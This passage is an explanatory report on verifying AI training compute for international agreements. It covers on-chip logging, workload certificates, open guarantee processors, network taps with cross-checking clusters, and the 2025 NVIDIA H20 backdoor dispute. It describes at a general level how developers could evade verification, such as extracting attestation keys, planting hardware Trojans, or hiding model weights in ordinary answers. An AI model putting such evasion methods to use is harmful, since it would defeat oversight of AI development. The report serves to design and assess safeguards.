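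The verifier would hold only the hash, so the model would stay secret. Later the operator would have to produce weights that match the hash and a record of the training that led to them, including the data, settings and saved intermediate versions. The two sides would then rerun parts of the training on computers they both trusted. If the reruns supported the record, the verifier could calculate the training compute from it, so the chip would not have to count operations itself.

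Shavit's example rate was one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, the cluster in the example would produce about 90,000 snapshots in 90 days, and the probability that a given chip recorded none would be

e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 8,000. A single snapshot from late enough in a prohibited run would be enough to expose it. An operator could not expect to escape by luck, and would have to defeat the logging, hide the chips or invent a convincing false record.

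The design therefore needs several things that attestation alone does not provide. The chipmaker would have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots, and the chip would have to reject older versions that do not. Someone would have to show that inventing a false record is impractical, which Shavit left as an open problem. Shavit also found no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until one existed.

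### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, developed the idea further in 2025. Their on-chip design relies on secure boot to ensure that the chip runs approved system software. That software would require the operator to declare each job in a fixed format, stating whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data are. It would then compare the declaration with the code and data the chip handles, and sign a certificate for the job stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data.

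The comparison is an unsolved problem. An operator might disguise a model's weights as something else, so the software could not rely on the declared memory locations. Baker and colleagues list checks that might help but do not claim they would be enough.

The operator might also withhold a certificate. Baker and colleagues propose four ways to prevent this. The chip could store a tamper-resistant count of the certificates it has issued. It could keep the certificates in memory that never loses power. It could stop working at full capacity unless the verifier regularly confirmed receiving the certificates. Or each certificate could state how many chip-hours the job took, so that the verifier could check whether the hours add up.

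In the example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days amount to 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer's certificates account for 15 million. At 40% utilisation, the other 6.6 million could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost enough to train another model at the EU threshold. The developer would have to produce the missing certificates or show that the chips were idle. This check works only if the verifier knows the total chip-hours from a source other than the chips.

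Certificates would not reveal a data centre the verifier did not know about. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues treat the chip's own security as one of six layers of verification. The others are devices that monitor network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a failure in the chip would not defeat the whole system. They think on-chip checks have the most severe security problems but could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because every other layer has to infer from outside what the chip is doing.

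### How mature the mechanisms are

None of this was ready for a treaty in 2026. In April, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari gave on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, and attestation strong enough to resist a government that has the chip the rating "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Attestation that builds on existing commercial features rated one step higher. The "currently deployable" mechanisms included cloud billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection.

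Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

NVIDIA's newer systems support confidential computing across more than one GPU at a time. The single-GPU limit that Ansari lists as a weakness, citing an older source, is therefore less serious now. But even with 72 GPUs per rack, the 10,000 chips in the example would fill about 139 racks, and a verifier would need evidence that covered all of them together.

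Designers of international agreements do not rely on on-chip checks alone. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four included on-chip verification and seven included on-site inspectors. They expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, outside measurements and on-chip checks to control the facilities that a verifier knows about. They are confident because, as a last resort, the power can be cut to any facility the verifier cannot clear. That would stop a violation whether or not the chips' reports are accurate, but it would also stop legitimate work, so reliable reports would still have considerable value.

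Existing rules depend on what developers report. Ansari found that none of the systems in the EU, the US or the UK had an independent technical way to check a reported figure. Companies' voluntary measures currently rely on people to check figures. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'.

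### Distrust in two directions

When open source developers worried about RDRAND, the computer's owner was the potential victim. The owner distrusted the chip's vendor, or a government behind the vendor, but controlled the software and had no reason to cheat.

A verifier of training compute has to distrust the chip's owner as well, because the owner may gain from a low count. The freedom to replace software protected Linux users from a suspect chip. Comparing the two cases suggests, though this is an inference, that the same freedom is a threat here, because it would let a dishonest developer remove the logging. Shavit's design and that of Baker and colleagues both take it away for this reason.

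The owner also has reason to be afraid, because the logging software could see the model's weights, code and training data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and the owner would not control that software. A vendor or verifier with hidden access could steal them. If the chip needed regular permission to keep working, whoever granted it could also switch the chip off. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, list protecting owners' secrets and resisting tampering by states among the unsolved problems.

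Baker and colleagues suggest some protections for the owner. A test could return only a pass or a fail, which would make it hard to smuggle out a model. Disabling a chip could require several parties to agree. Alternatively, the owner's chips could grant permission for the work while the verifier watched, so the verifier would learn about the work but could not block it.

Agreeing on who approves the firmware is harder. The vendor does so now, but Baker and colleagues say it may be possible to transfer that power to the verifier if the verifier distrusts the vendor. The chip's owner, perhaps a company in a rival country, would then have to run software that a foreign government had approved. If the owner approved the firmware instead, the verifier would be relying on the party it was trying to check.

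The severity of the problem depends on which countries are involved. Suppose the United States wanted to check a Chinese data centre that used NVIDIA chips. Because NVIDIA is American, the United States would worry mainly about the data centre's owner, and the owner about NVIDIA. If China wanted to check an American data centre with the same chips, NVIDIA and the owner would both be subject to the US government, so China would have to consider that they might be cooperating. Shavit noted in a footnote that firmware from a colluding chipmaker could contain a backdoor that disables the logging.

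### Why an honest vendor is not enough

If Intel could prove that it had put no backdoor in RDRAND, the proof would remove the suspicion that led Linux and FreeBSD to limit their reliance on the instruction. Ordinary faults would remain, but the owner and an honest vendor would both want to fix them. The same proof from NVIDIA would not be enough for a verifier of training compute, because the chip's owner might want to exploit the remaining faults.

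Even if NVIDIA has kept no copies of its chips' keys, signs only honest firmware and builds every chip exactly as designed, the owner still has the chips for years with no one else present. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. In 2025, academic researchers obtained attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Both companies replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, the set of attacks the products are designed to withstand.

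Like NVIDIA's exclusion, this may suit cloud customers but not a verifier who suspects the owner. Needing $1,000 of equipment would not deter the owner of the cluster in the example, which would cost $300 million at the price of $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use. A complete check of a GPU server includes a report from the main processor, so a weakness in Intel's or AMD's attestation also affects what a verifier can conclude about NVIDIA's chips.

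Honest vendors make mistakes too. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A vendor can fix some of these with new firmware but usually cannot repair hardware flaws in chips it has already sold. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. A cloud customer and an honest vendor both want such flaws fixed quickly, but an owner who wanted to cheat might prefer to keep the flawed chips.

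Ansari argues that verification hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. International inspectors apply the same standard to nuclear material. Shavit's design also takes this approach, on the grounds that most attacks on hardware would damage the chip in ways an inspector could see. This goal is more realistic than a perfectly secure chip, but the verifier needs regular physical access to the chips, a need that remote attestation was supposed to reduce. It also does not help against an attack that leaves no marks.

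Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features in the current and next generations of AI chips were unlikely to be robust. They acknowledged that existing features might prove secure enough, but evidence since then has not made that more likely.

### When less computing is enough

Even a perfect count would be useful only if training compute continued to indicate what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that cast doubt on this link. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier of AI. According to backslashN, the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

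A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of the year's Claude models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point on the same day, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers, because it believes it trains its models more efficiently.

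Lowering the threshold makes verification harder. At the speed and utilisation in the example, a 90-day run needs about 32,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations but only about 3,200 to reach 10²⁵. The smaller cluster is well below the 10,000 or so chips at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, as the computing needed falls, the search for hidden data centres will fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Better attestation would not prevent this, because the operators of a hidden data centre would not have to submit reports from its chips.

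backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov's reply was more cautious. The statement covers most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and what matters for an agreement is how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that efficiency gains in 2026 were equivalent to about three times as much computing. If so, a model that previously needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now need 10²⁶, which is still a large run. The caution is justified, but further gains of that size would soon bring such a model down to 10²⁵.

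Some of the alternatives would not count operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who called this measure "directionally much better than just compute". Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it leaves out the later stages of training.

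Under rules of this kind, the number of operations would matter less. The verifier would instead need proof from the chip that the model the developer submitted for testing was the one it had trained and was using, and that the test ran as agreed. Baker and colleagues propose that chips certify test results much as they would certify training. Those certificates would depend on the same secret key, in a chip that the developer still holds.

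## Ways to rely less on the chip vendor

A verifier could rely less on an AI chip's attestation, and on the chip's vendor, by inspecting chips, by monitoring the AI chip with a small chip whose design is published, or by checking the developer's work on machines that each side trusts for itself. All three ideas are still mostly proposals.

### Inspecting the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot check a finished leading-edge chip by looking inside it and still use the chip. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. An inspector could photograph one layer under a microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but it is unclear whether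 this would work for a whole chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip does not guarantee anything about another.

Inspectors therefore have to rely on samples. Suppose a verifier picks 300 of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example at random, destroys them, and recognises every rigged chip among them. If a share p of all the chips is rigged, the chance of finding at least one is about

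1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For a single rigged chip, the chance is simply 300 in 10,000.

| Rigged chips among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | about 95% |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million, or 3% of the price of the cluster, not counting laboratory work. If only one chip in the cluster were rigged, the verifier would have to destroy 9,500 chips, worth $285 million, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

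Inspecting a sample of chips is more useful to a verifier looking for hidden computing than to an owner protecting secrets. A developer who wanted to hide a large amount of computing would need to alter many chips, because 1% of the chips can do only about 1% of the work, and sampling is well suited to catching alterations on that scale. Theft might take only one altered chip. Harack and colleagues point out that a single rigged device inside a group of trusted chips might give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data, and they consider it infeasible to prevent this by inspecting finished chips.

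The assumption that inspectors recognise every rigged chip is also optimistic. Some Trojans change only the dopants in a few transistors, which makes them hard to see in images, and no photograph of a chip can show whether someone kept a copy of its key. Inspectors would also need the chip's design to compare with their images. Chip designers such as NVIDIA and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their governments would probably treat disclosure as a security risk. The same secrecy hinders joint supervision of the factories. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to protect a chip from design through manufacture, finds that no single technique is sufficient, and recommends combining several.

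Simpler chips are much easier to inspect. Engineers can reliably image a chip with a single layer and much larger features, but it is also much slower. Harack and colleagues conclude that a verification scheme needs either a way for rival states to build advanced chips together or a design that doesn't require trusting advanced chips.

### A monitoring chip with a published design

One way to avoid trusting the AI chip is to put a simpler chip between it and the outside world. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement a flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the report.

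In a flexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can read and encrypt them and sign statements about them. The guarantee processors in a cluster can also combine their records, so a verifier could receive a signed statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁵ operations to train, without learning the exact number. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

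The AI chip can remain a closed, leading-edge product, because the verifier relies on the guarantee processor instead. Petrie and colleagues want that processor to be fully open source, so that experts from rival states can question each design decision. For firmware approval, they suggest that any change to the rules the processor enforces could require signatures from several key states, or from a large majority of those taking part. No vendor or government could then change the rules alone, although a state whose signature was essential could delay an urgent security fix.

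Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor by extending one of two open source designs for a root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a block that companies can build into their own processors and accelerators. Both handle secure start-up, keys and attestation. A guarantee processor would also have to interpret the AI chip's work, which is a much bigger job. Petrie and colleagues would also like companies to publish their existing designs, such as the one for NVIDIA's GPU System Processor, which is one of three processors that NVIDIA has variously described as handling attestation.

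*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG report, says that people who distrust the guarantee processor's designers and manufacturers must be able to audit it. The processor also needs a secure random number generator, which raises the same problem as RDRAND. If Intel had published RDRAND's full design, reviewers could have confirmed that the design contained no encrypted counter, but they still could not have told from the output whether the factory had followed it. Mixing in random numbers from the owner and the verifier would probably help, as mixing RDRAND's output with other sources does in Linux.

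### What a proof can add

Publishing a design helps only if reviewers find its flaws, and a good backdoor is hard to find. A machine-checked proof offers stronger evidence. Someone states a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own area", in mathematical form and writes an argument that it holds. A computer then checks every step, and people who distrust the designer can run the check themselves.

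Such proofs have long taken too much work for most purposes. Verifying seL4, the kernel of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the verification software for flexHEGs while other AI systems check it. If AI also greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, they could plausibly cover all the firmware of a guarantee processor, and its designers could redo them for each new version. Engineers also describe digital circuits in code, so similar methods can apply to the processor's circuit.

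A proof covers only the stated property. A program proven never to crash with a memory error, for example, could still give wrong answers. A proof also cannot show that a noise source is random, because that is a fact about a physical object.

Most importantly, the proof is about a description of the chip, which the factory then turns into silicon. A Trojan added at the factory changes neither the description nor the proof. An open, proved design would have exposed Ts'o's hypothetical RDRAND, which was the vendor's own work, but not the altered generator that Becker and colleagues designed, because they assumed that the factory made the change.

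Open design makes inspection more useful because inspectors can compare their images with a published plan. Petrie and colleagues propose taking some components apart to inspect them. A guarantee processor does not need the newest manufacturing process, so it could be easier to image than a GPU and cheaper to destroy. But a sample of 300 would still have a 97% chance of missing a single rigged processor among 10,000.

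The remaining trust shifts to the factory and the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that early versions would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because they would have been produced without international scrutiny. In a mature system, every party would have to be satisfied with the supply chain. The enclosure would have to withstand a government that could attack it in private for years, a much higher standard than today's confidential computing meets.

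They expect strong physical security and sophisticated verification software to take several years to develop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more optimistic about one version. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a dedicated, publicly backed research programme.

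### Checking the work on each side's own machines

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that researchers should largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya proposes that each side use devices it trusts, and that the devices check one another. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones.

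The system begins with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The verifier places them on the links between the developer's AI servers and the outside world. A tap hashes each batch of traffic m and sends the verifier only the result,

h = H(m).

The verifier cannot work out the record m from its hash h, so the traffic stays secret. The developer keeps m, and if the developer later presents an altered record, its hash will not match h. This is called a commitment because it fixes the developer's records before the developer knows which ones the verifier will ask to check.

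The developer has reason to distrust the tap, because the verifier supplied it and all the traffic passes through it. An optical splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. In its simplest form, the splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together. It contains no logic that someone could rig, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

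At any later time, the verifier can choose some of the hashes at random as a challenge. The developer must load the matching records into an isolated room in its data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If the developer cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the clusters disagree, the two sides investigate.

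Repeating AI work takes fast chips, which nobody can verify. Cankaya proposes letting an ordinary AI accelerator do the arithmetic under the control of a much simpler device that the party trusts. The simple device passes on the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed result, so the accelerator can't copy it and has to do the calculation to produce a matching answer. The simple device then compares the two results. An NVIDIA chip could do this work without anyone relying on its attestation.

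The simple device could be small enough for a formal proof. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an earlier research design that checks a larger processor's results before releasing them. TrustGuard's prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

Random sampling is much more powerful here than in chip inspection, because checking a record does not destroy anything. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. In the earlier example, a developer hiding a run of 10²⁵ operations would have to misdescribe about a third of the cluster's work. If the verifier sampled records in proportion to the computing behind them, ten checks would miss the deception only about 2% of the time.

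Cankaya does not try to make cheating impossible. A government that has signed an agreement presumably wants to avoid getting caught, so cheating stops being worthwhile when

q × L > G,

where q is the chance of detection, L is the loss from getting caught and G is the expected gain. This argument is weaker for AI than for many other technologies. If a government believed that a secret model would give it a decisive advantage, G could be larger than any penalty the other side could impose.

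### Random numbers from two sides

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a more detailed design for one part of the system, a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic would pass. Some parts of network traffic have to contain unpredictable numbers for security. If either side chose those numbers alone, it could use them to send hidden messages.

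The gateway therefore uses a coin-flip protocol. The developer's device picks a random number a, and the verifier's device picks a random number b. Each first commits to its choice, and only then do both reveal them. The gateway uses

c = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ is XOR, the bit-by-bit comparison that Linux once used to add RDRAND's output. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. If at least one of the two numbers is random, c is random too, and neither side can control it.

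This is mixing in the strict sense. It also avoids the weakness that XOR had in Linux, because each side must commit to its number before seeing the other's.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a whole system that costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the $300 million cluster in the example, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. They are targets, because nobody has built the system.

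### What cross-checking would miss

The gateway also needs testing. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other engineers have built similar traffic filters that work at full speed, so closing this gap looks feasible.

The proposal does not address undeclared data centres. A tap monitors only the cables it is attached to, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave the search for hidden computing to others.

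Even at a declared site, taps on the outside links mainly prevent a developer from getting the results of secret work out of the building, and do not directly reveal the work. Someone could train a model inside and leave it there, at least for a while. To catch this, the verifier would need to account for how busy the chips were or tap the links between them, which carry far more data than the outside links. Training is therefore harder to monitor than inference. A reply in the online discussion of the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. That would leave out the most important part of verifying a limit on training compute, which is monitoring the training itself.

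The checks also depend on repeating the developer's work, and rounding can make even an honest rerun give a slightly different answer. Cankaya argues that a rerun can match exactly if the developer records the GPU model, the software versions, the model's weights, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a small language model, using software not yet designed for speed.

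Until exact reruns are practical, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could use that tolerance to hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak. In their worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

A hash or rerun might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier excuses every mismatch, a cheat can always blame the equipment, but the agreement will soon collapse if every mismatch is treated as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the details open.

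Finally, the system requires trusting guards instead of chips. Inspectors would have to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, check the cabling, and use sensors to look for hidden radio or sound signals. Arms inspectors are familiar with this kind of work, but it loses much of the convenience that made remote attestation attractive.

### A shared data centre

MIRI also published a simpler idea in 2024, when Scher and Thiergart suggested that a verifier could rerun some of a developer's declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The developer would then show that its chips had too few unexplained hours left to break the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still lists rerunning work on mutually trusted hardware as an option.

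The two sides would need only one fairly small facility, which they could guard and inspect far more thoroughly than they could every data centre in a country. Harack and colleagues suggest placing it in neutral territory. Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers while the developer supervises their use.

The developer and the verifier have to trust the same chips, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". The developer has to worry about theft if the verifier supplies them, and the verifier has to worry about false results if the developer does. Under Cankaya's plan, each party brings its own equipment and the records never leave the developer's building. But the plan requires a secure room in every monitored data centre, and Cankaya acknowledges that each additional room is another place where secrets could leak.

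The two plans could be combined. Harack and colleagues ask whether two or three independently designed systems could record the same network traffic and raise an alarm if their records differ, even if no single system is trusted by everyone. A shared data centre could use the same principle, with each side's computers housed together. That would leave fewer rooms to guard, but the developer would still have to transfer its secrets.

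### Three decades of warhead inspection

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. The object's radiation can confirm this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which are sealed instruments that measure the radiation and display only yes or no.

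Neither side has a good reason to trust such an instrument. The owner fears that it records the secret measurement, and the inspector fears that it always gives the answer the owner wants. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make a green light appear whenever it wants.

*Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had developed a trusted processor for these instruments, and that a Russian weapons laboratory was developing its own, drawing partly on its evaluation of the American one. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after almost thirty years of research there was still no viable, widely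 accepted system. Designers found it hard to demonstrate that their instruments had no hidden switches. Cankaya cites this history as a reason not to attempt the same thing with AI chips, which are vastly more complicated.

Kütt and Glaser built an inspection system around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, and its features are about 8 micrometres in size, more than 350 times the 22 nanometres of Intel's Ivy Bridge process. According to Princeton Engineering, scientists can check every transistor in it.

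Using an old chip also helps. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) explains that the designers of such a chip never imagined anyone would use it for sensitive measurements, so they had little reason to add a backdoor for that purpose. Glaser's system stores its secret data on punched cards. The prototype by Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe computer and a standard radiation detector, and could detect subtle differences between radiation signatures in two to three minutes.

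A 6502, the processor in an Apple IIe, is too slow to monitor an AI data centre. It runs at about a million clock cycles a second and handles one byte at a time, while a single 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, or about 12,500 bytes per cycle. But a very simple chip might be enough for the last step of an audit, where a device compares a few short verdicts and decides whether to release them. This is an inference from the nuclear work, and Cankaya's design assumes more modern hardware for the trusted devices.

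A more encouraging example from arms control is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, which relied on new equipment that let American inspectors check missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility. Harack and colleagues credit this equipment with much of the treaty's success and note that work on it began years before the signing. However, the inspectors were checking large physical objects and did not have to establish what a computer was doing.

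### How far cross-checking resembles mixing

A verifier would most like to copy Linux's protection against a rigged random number generator. Cross-checking resembles that protection more than attestation does, although this comparison is an inference.

The coin-flip protocol is a true case of mixing, because one honest side is enough to make the result random. Similarly, if the audit requires all the clusters to agree, one honest cluster is enough to stop a false verdict. The verifier does not need to trust the developer's or the third party's machines, as long as its own work correctly.

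But a bad source does much more damage in an audit than in an entropy pool. Linux can still produce good random numbers from its other sources if RDRAND fails, and nobody has to know which source was at fault. An audit in which one cluster fails produces no verdict until someone finds out why. Suppose each of three clusters makes an accidental error once in 1,000 audits. The clusters would disagree in about three audits out of 1,000, so a programme of 300 audits would produce about one false alarm. A party that wanted to obstruct the process could cause as many false alarms as it liked.

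Adding sources also creates a risk that does not arise in Linux. A kernel can mix in a hostile source without revealing anything about the others, but every cluster in the audit room has to process the developer's secret records. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaking from that room could matter. A cluster rigged to fail at a chosen moment could leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to accept.

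Both methods require independent sources. Three clusters that use the same flawed chip or software could all produce the same error, so their agreement would prove very little. Cankaya therefore wants the clusters to use different hardware, software and suppliers.

Linux could draw extra entropy from the timing of devices that almost every computer already had, but a verifier needs a processor of its own. Cankaya assumes that a party will not trust any processor it did not manufacture and assemble domestically, even after inspection. Few countries could meet that standard. A government without its own chip industry would have to rely on an ally's processors and decide how far to trust the ally.

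## Government and vendor disputes over chip backdoors since 2025

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip. It told the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit relevant materials, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). NVIDIA had designed the H20, a data-centre GPU, to comply with US export controls, and the US government had lifted a ban on selling it to China only about two weeks earlier. At the time, NVIDIA expected to sell hundreds of thousands of H20s in China, even though the country has its own chip industry.

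### The charge against the H20

The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). That wording implies that NVIDIA knew how to build the technology, but not that it had built it into the H20. A press account quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) reported a stronger claim, that the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking". The regulator did not name the experts or describe any test of a chip.

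NVIDIA denied the charge the same day. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was "skeptical" that NVIDIA had deliberately built in a backdoor, and pointed to the lack of detail in the announcement. A reader quoted him in the comments on Schneier's post, where others asked why the regulator relied on AI experts instead of security researchers, and how a GPU that does not handle a computer's network connection could receive a shutdown command. Such a command could still reach the GPU through the computer around it, which usually has a network connection, because NVIDIA also writes the GPU's firmware and driver.

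The timing suggests that US policy worried the regulator at least as much as the chip itself. A week before the summons, the US government's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". According to Geopolitechs, these plans were the regulator's key reason for acting. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that makers of foreign chips might have planted backdoors in them during design or manufacture.

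### What could have settled it

NVIDIA could not prove that the H20 had no backdoor, just as Intel could not prove that RDRAND had none. The earlier cases suggest that documents could have proved the charge much more easily than they could have refuted it. An internal specification for a hidden shutdown command or a public demonstration on a purchased H20 would have been strong evidence, but no such evidence is public.

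To try to refute the charge, NVIDIA could have given the regulator its firmware's source code. The regulator's engineers could then have compiled the code and compared the result with the firmware on chips from ordinary shipments. A match would have shown that they had the right code, but they would still have had to find any well-hidden flaw in it, obtain the chip's design, and check that the factory had followed that design. NVIDIA would have disclosed some of its most valuable secrets to a rival government in return for, at best, a statement that the engineers had found no backdoor.

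The tracking accusation was easier to test than one about a backdoor in a random number generator. A chip has to send a message out of the building to report its location, and the data centre's operator controls the cables. The operator can record all outgoing traffic or cut the chips off from outside networks. A remote shutdown mechanism is harder to rule out, because a chip that has never shut down may never have received the command.

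Unlike the NIST curves, the H20 came with no public numbers that outsiders could check. The regulator never published what NVIDIA submitted, if anything, so outsiders could not judge NVIDIA's answer either.

### The Chip Security Act

By then, the lawmakers' call that the regulator cited had become a bill. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and four House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later. The bill is meant to detect chip smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many still get there. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives one estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced smuggling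 routes that were still active, through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill that would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: facility inspections, company attestations, and location pings.

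An inspection is an audit or inventory at the approved site. In a company attestation, a US-headquartered company certifies that it keeps secure control of the chips. This is unrelated to the attestation reports that a GPU signs. In a ping, a server sends the chip a signal and uses the reply time to calculate the maximum distance between them. The Commerce Department would decide which options are acceptable.

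*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the bill's March text with the 2025 version and finds that most deadlines are longer.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms required | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
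| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

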